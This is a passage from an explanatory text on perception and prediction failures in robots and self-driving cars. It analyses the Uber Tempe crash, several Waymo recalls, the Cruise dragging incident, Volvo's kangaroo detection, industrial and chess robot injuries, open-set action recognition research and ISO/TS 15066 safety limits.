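Many readers know a simpler version of the crash, in which Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. Beene and Levin (2019) reported this in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers*, two weeks before the NTSB met to determine the cause. They relied on documents the agency had just released. One of these, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

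The final report repeats that sentence almost word for word, so the press did not invent the claim. But the report also describes the design more exactly. The software could detect and identify pedestrians, and near a crosswalk it could give them a goal. Away from crosswalks it gave them no explicit goal, but it might still predict from their observed speed and direction that they would cross, as long as it kept detecting them and labeling them as pedestrians. The software never labeled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it could not make this prediction about her.

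The final report is not entirely consistent about the role of the missing crosswalk. One passage attributes the system's failure to label her a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. The analysis instead treats the wrong label, the discarded history and the missing goal of jaywalking as separate causes of the wrong prediction. The analysis is more convincing, because the report doesn't mention crosswalks where it describes how the software classified objects.

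After the crash, Uber added jaywalking to the software's list of goals for pedestrians. That goal doesn't help when the software labels a pedestrian "bicycle" or "other".

### Whether novelty was the cause

A person pushing a bicycle across a road at night looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. The changing labels suggest that the woman may have matched neither category well, and Uber's training data may have contained few such examples. But the NTSB does not explain why the labels changed, and its timeline includes no confidence scores, such as a classifier's softmax percentages, that might show how close the alternatives were.

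The rest of the evidence suggests that the situation was not new. Uber allowed its cars to test at night and on this road, so it had chosen to operate them in these conditions. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for them. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk of people crossing away from crosswalks.

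The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, might have handled the situation, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result look better than it would with real ones. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, also ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

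### The operator and the company

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. It attributes that failure to her looking at her phone. Records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the car's inward-facing camera showed that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the center console. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before.

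The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. When police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer in the same car could see a person standing at the roadside from 637 feet away.

The NTSB also blames Uber for assessing risks inadequately and supervising its operators poorly. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the company had done little to counter this. It seldom reviewed its camera footage, and about five months before the crash it cut the crew from two people to one, partly because a new tablet made it easier to log events. The agency lists two other factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing well enough.

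The software still matters despite these findings, because its part in the crash shows how a wrong label becomes a wrong movement. Uber had designed an experimental system that would sometimes fail and had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, so the crash required both to fail at once. The operator and the company matter at least as much as the software in explaining why a person died.

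Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had changed several of the steps that failed:

- The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes even if that can only soften the impact.
- Braking can build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³. By the same arithmetic as above, this shortens a stop from 44 mph to about 31 meters.
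- Volvo's emergency braking stays on while Uber's system drives.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through newer software. It told the NTSB that this software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the newer software included other changes too, so the result can't show how much any single repair contributed.

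### Assumptions that come with a label

In Tempe, the system used an object's label to predict its movement. It assumed that an object labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane and that one labeled "other" would stay still. Using labels this way can help, because a parked car and a running dog call for different predictions even if they are equally far away. But one recognition error can then cause several errors about movement, and the planner has no independent way to detect them.

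A robot can also move wrongly after labelling an object correctly, if the object does not move as its category normally does. This may have happened to the two Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup in Phoenix. Most vehicles travel roughly in the direction they point, and most towed vehicles follow the one in front. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned at a considerable angle, so it stayed at a slant to the tow truck and did not track behind it.

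Waymo has confirmed that its software mispredicted the pickup's motion, but has not said what motion it predicted. The software could have predicted that the pickup would drive off in the direction it was facing, or that it would swing back into line behind the tow truck. Either mistake would have made the Waymo cars' lane look clearer than it was. The public documents also don't show whether the software identified the pickup as a vehicle, or as one under tow.

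No outside investigation comparable to the NTSB's has supplied the missing details. The notice from NHTSA (2024), the US road-safety regulator, gives no more detail about the error than Waymo's filing does. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished updating all 444 affected systems by 12 January 2024, but did not disclose what it had changed. Novelty is a more plausible cause of a collision in this case than in any other here, but the explanation comes from the company that built the software.

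### How dangerous a thing seems

Recognition can also determine how hard a robot tries to avoid something. Waymo's recall over poles followed a May 2024 collision in which one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole during a slow pullover in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) says that one of the conditions under which this could happen is that the perception system had assigned the pole a "low damage score".

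The filing does not define the score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision would do, which would let a car drive over a plastic bag without braking. If so, the software could have detected the pole, located it correctly and still scored it as harmless to hit.

A low score could cause a collision only if the pole also stood within the road and in the car's intended path, the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and there was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

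### Hopping kangaroos

Assumptions can also affect a robot's estimate of where an object is. In 2017 Volvo was trying to adapt its animal detection to Australia. According to BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, the company's S90 and XC90 models had a feature called Large Animal Detection that monitored the road for deer, elk and caribou. Kangaroos were new to this system, although an Australian motorists' association attributed 80% of the country's animal collisions to them.

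David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told ABC News that a kangaroo is harder to recognize because its shape changes when it sits, stands or moves (Matthews, 2017). He said it also looks farther away in mid-hop and closer again when it lands. Matthews explains that this happens because Volvo's system used the ground as its reference point for distance.

Some geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a camera at height h looks at an animal at distance d on a flat road. The line of sight past the animal's feet meets the road exactly where the animal stands, so software can work out the distance from the position of the feet in the image. If the feet are at height y above the road, the line continues and meets the road farther away, at

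d′ = d × h / (h − y)

If a camera were 1.4 meters above the ground and a kangaroo were 20 meters ahead, a hop that lifted the animal's feet half a meter would raise the estimated distance to 31 meters. The estimate would return to 20 meters when the kangaroo landed. A car that relied on the larger estimate would brake too late, and one that compared the two estimates could badly misjudge the animal's speed. These numbers are illustrative because Volvo did not publish its method.

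There is much less evidence for this case than for Tempe. It is mainly a manager's remarks to a broadcaster about a problem found during development, and there was no accident to investigate. The World Economic Forum (2017) reports that Volvo had studied kangaroos for 18 months at a nature reserve near Canberra and still had no reliable way to detect them.

Volvo was reportedly developing a system with both radar and a camera. Radar measures distance directly, so it is unclear why a kangaroo's hop caused the system so much trouble. Large Animal Detection was a feature of cars with human drivers, although the headlines were about driverless cars. Pickett told ABC News that the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia.

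### The death at a South Korean produce center

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his 40s at a produce center that packed bell peppers in Goseong, South Korea. The man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot, which lifted boxes onto pallets. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported the police's first theory, that the sensor had recognized him as a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) wrote that the machine had "apparently failed to differentiate him from the boxes".

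Police gave a different account two days after the death. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reports that the head of investigations at the local police station said the robot was a simple machine without advanced AI. An unnamed officer said security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. The officer denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that police told the Associated Press early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine.

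The established facts are the death, the type of machine and the man's task. Police said that the robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and that he died of head and chest injuries. The account of how the sensor reacted comes only from early police statements, one of them anonymous, made while police were still checking the machine for defects.

If the later account is right, the robot's sensor correctly detected a box. The match triggered a fixed movement that was safe only if nobody was holding the box, which the robot apparently could not check. A sensor that recognized boxes more accurately would have triggered the same movement.

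## How robots misread unfamiliar human actions

In Goseong, the danger apparently came from what the man was doing with the box. Many robots that work around people have to estimate what they are doing and where they will move next. Their software does this by comparing movements with learned patterns, so an action that fits none of those patterns can mislead it even when it has correctly identified the person.

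### From movement to label

A single camera frame rarely shows which action a person is performing. Someone with one arm out may be reaching for a cup, putting it down or pointing at it, so an action recognizer works on a clip of perhaps two seconds.

Some recognizers process the images directly. Their filters span time as well as height and width, so a filter can respond to an edge that moves left but not to one that stays still. Others start with a pose estimator, a program that marks the body's joints in every frame. A two-second clip of 60 frames, with 25 joints per frame and three coordinates per joint, becomes 4,500 numbers. This removes distractions such as clothing and wallpaper, but it also removes the object in the person's hand, which is often the best clue to the action.

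In both designs, a network condenses the clip into features, and its last layer turns them into a label or a path. Labels such as "walking" or "reaching" usually come with softmax percentages. A path predictor can skip the label and output future positions, often as several alternative paths with a probability for each. A car mostly needs the path, but a robot arm that shares a workbench may also need the label, because it should respond differently to a worker handing over a part than to one reaching past it.

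### Why actions are harder than objects

A single image can show a whole mug, but a robot usually has to respond to an action before it is over, and many actions begin alike. Waiting longer makes recognition more reliable but leaves less time to respond. Suppose a worker's hand moves at 1 m/s towards a screwdriver 60 cm away, and the robot's gripper is next to the screwdriver. If reaching for the screwdriver and reaching for the gripper look the same over the first 40 cm, the robot has 0.2 seconds to respond once it can tell them apart.

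Actions also lack clear start and end points. The software has to choose which stretch of video to examine. A short stretch may capture only part of a slow action, while a long one may include two different actions.

The same movement can also mean different things. A raised palm may be a pedestrian's thank-you or a police officer's order to stop. To tell them apart, the recognizer has to take the person's role and the setting into account. Intention is even harder to recognize because no camera records it directly.

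Yet relying on the setting can also cause errors. Most video clips of people swimming show a lot of water, so a network may learn to recognize the water instead of the strokes, much as the forklift classifier could rely on yellow floor markings. It might then label a man who has fallen into a pool as swimming.

### Recognizers that can answer "unknown"

Bao, Yu and Kong (2021) addressed both unknown actions and misleading backgrounds in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows clearly how a recognizer can distinguish an action that could be either of two known ones from an action unlike any it knows.

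Their network replaces softmax scores with an amount of evidence e_k for each label k, which is zero or more. With K labels, the calculation is:

1. Add one to each amount: α_k = e_k + 1.
2. Add up the results: S = Σ α_k.
3. The probability of label k is α_k / S, and the uncertainty is u = K / S.

Here is how this works for a made-up recognizer with the labels walking, standing and reaching:

| Evidence for walking, standing, reaching | Probability of "walking" | Uncertainty u |
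|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 93% | 0.10 |
| 27, 27, 0 | 49% | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 1.00 |

In the second row, the network finds plenty of evidence, split between two familiar actions, so u is low. In the third row, it finds no evidence. A robot could treat a clip as unknown whenever u exceeds a threshold. Softmax percentages can't distinguish these two cases because they discard the overall level of the scores.

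The basic training only rewards the network for finding evidence for the right label in familiar clips. Bao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for being certain and wrong, or uncertain and right. To make the network rely less on backgrounds, they also trained companion networks that could make little use of frame order, and pushed the main network to learn features statistically independent of the companion networks' features.

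The system was trained on UCF-101, a collection of online videos of 101 actions, and the unknown actions came from two other collections, HMDB-51 and Moments in Time. Its score was the chance that it gave a random unknown clip a higher uncertainty than a random known one, so guessing would score 50%. With SlowFast, the strongest of the four video networks tested, the method scored about 83% on HMDB-51 and 87% on Moments in Time, compared with about 79% and 83% for ordinary softmax confidence.

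So the improvement was modest, and on HMDB-51 the ranking was still wrong for about one pair in six. The test was also easier than a robot's task in one respect, because the clips had already been cut to show the action. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, arguing that minimizing a loss of this general kind does not train a network to measure its own lack of knowledge accurately. If so, low evidence on unfamiliar clips would be a useful tendency that engineers have to test for, because the mathematics does not guarantee it.

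Methods developed for video don't necessarily work well on recordings of body joints. Peng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Open Set Scenarios for Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, tested seven established open-set methods on three collections of joint recordings and found that they generalized poorly. Joint data is sparse and has no background. Their own method, which compares what the network learns from joint positions, the bones between joints and joint velocities, did better than the seven. This matters for factory robots because joint positions are an obvious choice of input when lighting and clothing vary.

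### Predicting the path of someone who behaves differently

A path predictor has no "unknown" label, and its errors can be hard to notice because almost any path looks plausible. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2020) used recordings of pedestrians from five scenes to test what path-predicting networks had learned. The usual test trains a network on four scenes, then uses it on the fifth to predict 4.8 seconds of each person's walk from the preceding 3.2 seconds.

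The researchers' alternative needed no training. It assumed that everybody keeps walking at their last observed speed and in the same direction:

x(t + n) = x(t) + n · [x(t) − x(t − 1)]

Here x(t) is the person's latest position and n is the number of time steps ahead. This formula outperformed the best neural predictors of the time. Schöller and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned patterns of movement specific to the training locations, which made their predictions worse elsewhere. For instance, a network trained on a square where most people turn towards a station entrance might predict the same turn where there is no station.

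These averages make the formula look somewhat better than it is, because most people in such recordings walk fairly straight. It fails as soon as somebody stops or turns. Newer networks are also better than those of 2020. Still, the formula would probably have predicted the path of the woman in Tempe better than Uber's software did.

Automated cars can also misread drivers who depart from familiar patterns. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) took recorded drives and searched for small, physically possible changes that would most disrupt predictions of where the vehicle would go next. Across three predictors and three datasets, these changes increased the average error by more than 150%. In case studies, a driver who followed such a path near an automated car could cause it to make unsafe decisions. Ordinary odd driving would increase the error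 less, because the search targeted the worst case. But the altered drives remained close to normal ones, so a predictor can fail on driving that doesn't look strange to an onlooker.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 near San Francisco to clear debris. Potter explains in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that this is a routine procedure called a traffic break. A driverless Waymo car approached and began to look for a way around. Video from another vehicle shows the Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and pausing before one of the patrol cars swerves into the gap.

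*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo also drove briefly onto the shoulder. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the Waymo, and that it then stayed back with the other traffic. The agency had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident.

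Patrol cars, lanes and slow traffic are all familiar to a self-driving car, but the officers signaled drivers to stay back by how they drove. A human driver would probably realize that officers holding up a whole freeway want everyone to stay behind them, even if there is room to pass. A planner that treats the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles would treat that room as a chance to pass.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is what happened, because the hesitation fits several explanations. The software may have failed to recognize the patrol cars as police. It may have recognized them but had no pattern for a traffic break, or it may have recognized the break and planned badly anyway. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, favors an explanation like the second for automated vehicles in general. He told a television station that they can identify everything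 on the road, but "many times, it can't understand context" (quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

The police procedure is routine, and a company that offers freeway rides should expect it, but it may have been rare in the training data. California's motor vehicle department cited the attempt when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

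### A stop signal that did not last

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one covers closed freeway lanes and the other covers intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed an earlier collision at an intersection, not the incident on Interstate 280.

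AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarizes filing 26E087. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car had therefore recognized the gesture correctly and acted on it. Waymo found that the software did not adequately keep following the command while the person directing traffic was out of sight, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article on the recalls in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The collision was the only one Waymo linked to the defect.

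Part of what makes actions difficult is that their meaning can outlast them. An officer may raise a hand for two seconds and expect drivers to wait for a minute. The software needs some record that the order is still in force, together with a rule for when it ends. If any clear view of an empty intersection ends it, the car moves too early, as it did here. If only a second gesture from the same officer ends it, the car could wait indefinitely after that officer has walked away. Uber's software in Tempe had similarly lost something it had already observed. (Waymo cars had also moved off too early after stopping for school buses, as the company acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).)

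A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same collision, although the public copy, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), omits the exact day. The reported crash happened in Austin, Texas, in May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove on. A passenger car entered from the side at an officer's direction, and its front left side struck the Waymo's front right side. The Waymo had slowed to yield and was traveling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but tow trucks removed both vehicles.

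Waymo does not mention a signal to stop in its narrative, so without the later recall, a reader could mistake the crash for an ordinary misjudgment of a gap. Waymo also states on the form that the car was within its operational design domain, so the company did not regard police-directed traffic as outside what the car was meant to handle. Its software already had some ability to respond to officers. In January 2026, another Waymo car in Los Angeles had a green light but began to slow for an officer directing traffic from the edge of the road, according to a second report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces.

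The better supported figure for the recall's size is 4,488 vehicles. Rivers gives this number, apparently for each of the two recalls, and so do AutoSpies and Tiền Phong. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, notes one report of 3,871. That number appears in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter about a different Waymo recall in June, so someone probably carried it over from that earlier recall.

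Waymo began installing the fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280. Waymo designed the fix for gestures at intersections, so the timing doesn't show that it failed, but it does suggest how narrowly such a repair can apply. As Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police sometimes need drivers to ignore the usual rules and follow instructions, and officers can give those instructions with a hand or with a moving car.

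### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger during a chess game at the Moscow Open (Henley, 2022, *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent*, the Guardian). The robot had taken one of the boy's pieces, and he started his reply before the robot had finished. The arm pinned his finger for several seconds until adults freed him.

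Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said a player has to give the robot time to answer and the boy had hurried. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the child had apparently broken the safety rules.

There is no public technical investigation, and none of the officials' statements describes a camera that could detect hands. If the machine had one and misclassified this hand as a chess piece, that would be a recognition error. But a chess robot can work without such a camera. It has to detect which squares are occupied and determine where to lower its gripper, and it can then carry out a fixed movement on the assumption that the opponent will wait. A robot built this way can't detect an early move, so its failure to respond to one would not be a misreading.

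The robot also pinched the boy's finger for several seconds. An arm that measured resistance and released its grip would probably have let go sooner, so the robot either lacked this safeguard or had its threshold set too high to protect a child's finger. The boy's action was new only in that the robot's script did not include it. Anyone who has watched children play chess would expect one of them to move early.

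### Force limits and separation distances

Engineers can protect people whether or not the robot understands what those people are doing. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, describes two ways to do this for industrial robots that share a space with workers. The organization has since added this material to the 2025 edition of its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218.

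The first is to keep a minimum distance, which the robot calculates from how fast a person could approach:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

S_h is how far the person can travel before the robot stops, S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z covers measurement errors.

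Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. In those 0.4 seconds, a person walking at the commonly assumed speed of 1.6 m/s could cover 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 meters, and the robot would cover 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 meters. The robot must therefore start reacting when the person is 0.89 meters away, plus the allowances C and Z.

A laser scanner can measure the distance without identifying anything. The formula assumes a maximum speed instead of predicting what the person will do, so the calculation is the same whether they are crawling, dancing or reaching for a screwdriver. The protection depends on that limit, so someone who lunges faster than 1.6 m/s can use up the safety margin.

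The second approach permits contact but limits its force. For a hand or finger trapped against something, ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. It allows twice as much for a brief bump in which the hand can move away. Engineers can turn the limit for a bump into a maximum speed:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_h and m_r are the moving masses of the hand and the robot. The specification models a hand as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. For a robot with a moving mass of 6 kg, μ is about 0.55 kg, and v = 280 / √(0.55 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s.

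The lower limit applies to a trapped finger, and both the arm and the gripper have to stay within it. A chess piece is so light that a robot could move it with far less than 140 newtons, and a weaker grip might have prevented the injury in Moscow even without a camera. Pressure matters too, because a thin edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area. The specification's values are for adult workers, so a designer would have to choose lower ones for a seven-year-old.

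Both methods slow the robot down, which makes them impractical for some jobs. A robot that stacks heavy boxes may need more force than a person can safely withstand, so people have to be kept away from it by distance or a fence. Limiting force also does little to protect people from a robot carrying a knife. A self-driving car in traffic can't keep enough clear space around it to allow for anything a nearby person might do. At 65 mph, with steady braking of 7 m/s², it needs about 60 meters to stop. It therefore still has to rely on a prediction that most people on the sidewalk will stay there.

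## Novel events on the road

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The driverless car also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Its software had correctly recognized the pedestrian, the other car and their movements up to that point, so the parts of the event were familiar, but it had no suitable response to their combination.

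Cruise (2024) later published a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent, attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied. The public version redacts many technical details, but readers can still trace the error from one inference to the next.

### A pedestrian thrown into the lane

At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

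| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Software's inference or response |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Tracks her and the Nissan correctly |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the car's lane |
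| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 meters) from the point of impact | Tracks her only intermittently; no braking |
| −0.25 | The car is doing 19.1 mph | Detects "occupied space" ahead, brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Infers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | Does not accept this as a place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again with her underneath | Begins to pull over |
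| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | Registers a malfunction and starts to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

The first gap in the software's reasoning appeared before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). According to Koopman, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, the paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But the planner compared each path only with the Cruise car's own, so it did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide.

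A computer could easily check every pair of nearby objects for a possible collision, since 30 objects make only 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Predicting what happens after a collision is much harder, because a body can tumble in almost any direction. A cautious planner could slow down whenever it predicted a collision in the next lane, without predicting the direction, but it would also slow down for many collisions that never happen.

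The second gap came after the Nissan hit the woman. The software began to lose track of her during the roughly 1.7 seconds she was on the Nissan's hood and then its roof. It last labeled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead. Braking for an unknown object was sensible, and a better response than Uber's software had made in Tempe, but it came too late to slow the car by more than half a mile per hour before impact.

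Koopman describes the car as behaving as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. Its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her a few feet away, and she was still there after the tracker lost her. As in Tempe, the system did not keep earlier observations, which in this case would have explained the bump.

### Why the car drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to estimate which side of the car had been struck, then chose a response to match. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was still in view, so the software placed her beside the car and inferred a side impact.

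The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. It had wrongly put the collision in this less severe category, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed where it was, but the lane's edge was mislabeled in its map, so the software rejected the position and the car moved.

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a camera on the left side. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. At 3.8 seconds, a wheel lost traction because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later, the accumulated mismatch between the wheels triggered a check designed to find mechanical faults, which stopped the car. Koopman notes, citing the Quinn Emanuel report, that the maneuver might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

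The dragging resulted from an error about the pedestrian's position, and better labeling alone would not have prevented it. When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, including objects it could not identify. Exponent therefore ruled out the lost "pedestrian" label as a cause of the second movement.

People could understand the scene almost immediately. A remote operator in Arizona later recalled seeing a woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. The operators connected to the car within about five seconds, but it had started moving again after a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that a car that has probably struck a person and then lost track of them should not move until somebody has checked.

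The designers had the car pull over because a car that stops in a live lane can cause another crash. Moving it out of traffic reduces the risk in many minor collisions. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, and Koopman concludes that components can work as designed and still be inadequate for the situation.

### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian might have been unavoidable even if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when the car was 6.6 meters away and doing 18.4 mph, would just have prevented contact. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was going slightly slower and had roughly 23 meters left (2.9 seconds at about 8 meters per second). That is more than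 three times the distance it needed to stop, so even a full second spent interpreting the scene would have left enough room.

The car could therefore have stopped if it had been commanded to brake. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, assuming that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. However, Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and, unlike the car, would not have driven on without investigating.

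Koopman also criticizes what the car did earlier. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's traffic rules require drivers to reduce speed when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A lower speed would have left more time to respond to anything that went wrong afterwards.

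In interviews with Quinn Emanuel, Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They were right that the exact sequence was unusual, and few engineers would have written a test for it. But it ended with a person under the car, which is a foreseeable result of hitting a pedestrian. The novelty of the sequence helps explain why the software lost track of her, but explains much less about why the car drove on.

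By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before that night. That record is some evidence of careful driving, but little evidence of how well the software would respond to hitting a person, because the fleet had hardly ever needed that response.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The regulator complained that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise employees admitted they had failed to point it out when they presented a video. Quinn Emanuel found poor judgment and leadership but no evidence of intent to deceive.

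### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. During 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, even though road construction is far more common than a pedestrian being thrown from another car.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Each time, a car did not recognize the signs closing a ramp and drove past them. The closures were planned, so in principle Waymo could have marked them on the cars' maps beforehand. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its fleet learned about and responded to closures.

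On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. People understand that a row of cones closes a lane, even when the gaps are wide enough for a car. A robot can detect every cone and still miss the closure, because only the arrangement of the cones shows it. If its software treats the cones as separate obstacles to steer around, the gaps look like open road.

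Waymo says its software inappropriately prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. These failures occur at different stages. Planners commonly give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest. With invented penalties of 8 for staying behind a stalled truck and 5 for entering a closed lane, the car would drive between the cones even if it had recognized the closure. If it hadn't recognized the closure, entering the lane might carry no penalty, and the car would make the same movement for a different reason.

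Elliot Slade told CBS News that in a similar incident in May, his Waymo passed construction signs and flashing lights and then sped up, with police behind it. The car may have failed to detect the construction zone, or it may have sped up to get away from something its software rated as worse, and a passenger can't tell which from inside the car.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, covering 3,871 vehicles. In the original filing of 17 June, Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. The amended version of 2 July describes a remedy with several parts:

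- The software recognizes freeway construction zones better.
- It gives them more weight relative to other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in one.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo also identifies planned closures more reliably and lets remote staff help more when a car enters one.

The first two changes address both errors in the filing's "and/or", so they don't show which one caused the cars to enter the closures. Fixing both made sense if Waymo could not tell which was responsible, or if different cars had failed in different ways. But it makes the filing less useful to outsiders who want to know whether the closures were unfamiliar to the recognizer.

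Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June, before the update reached the last cars on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates their return to July instead.

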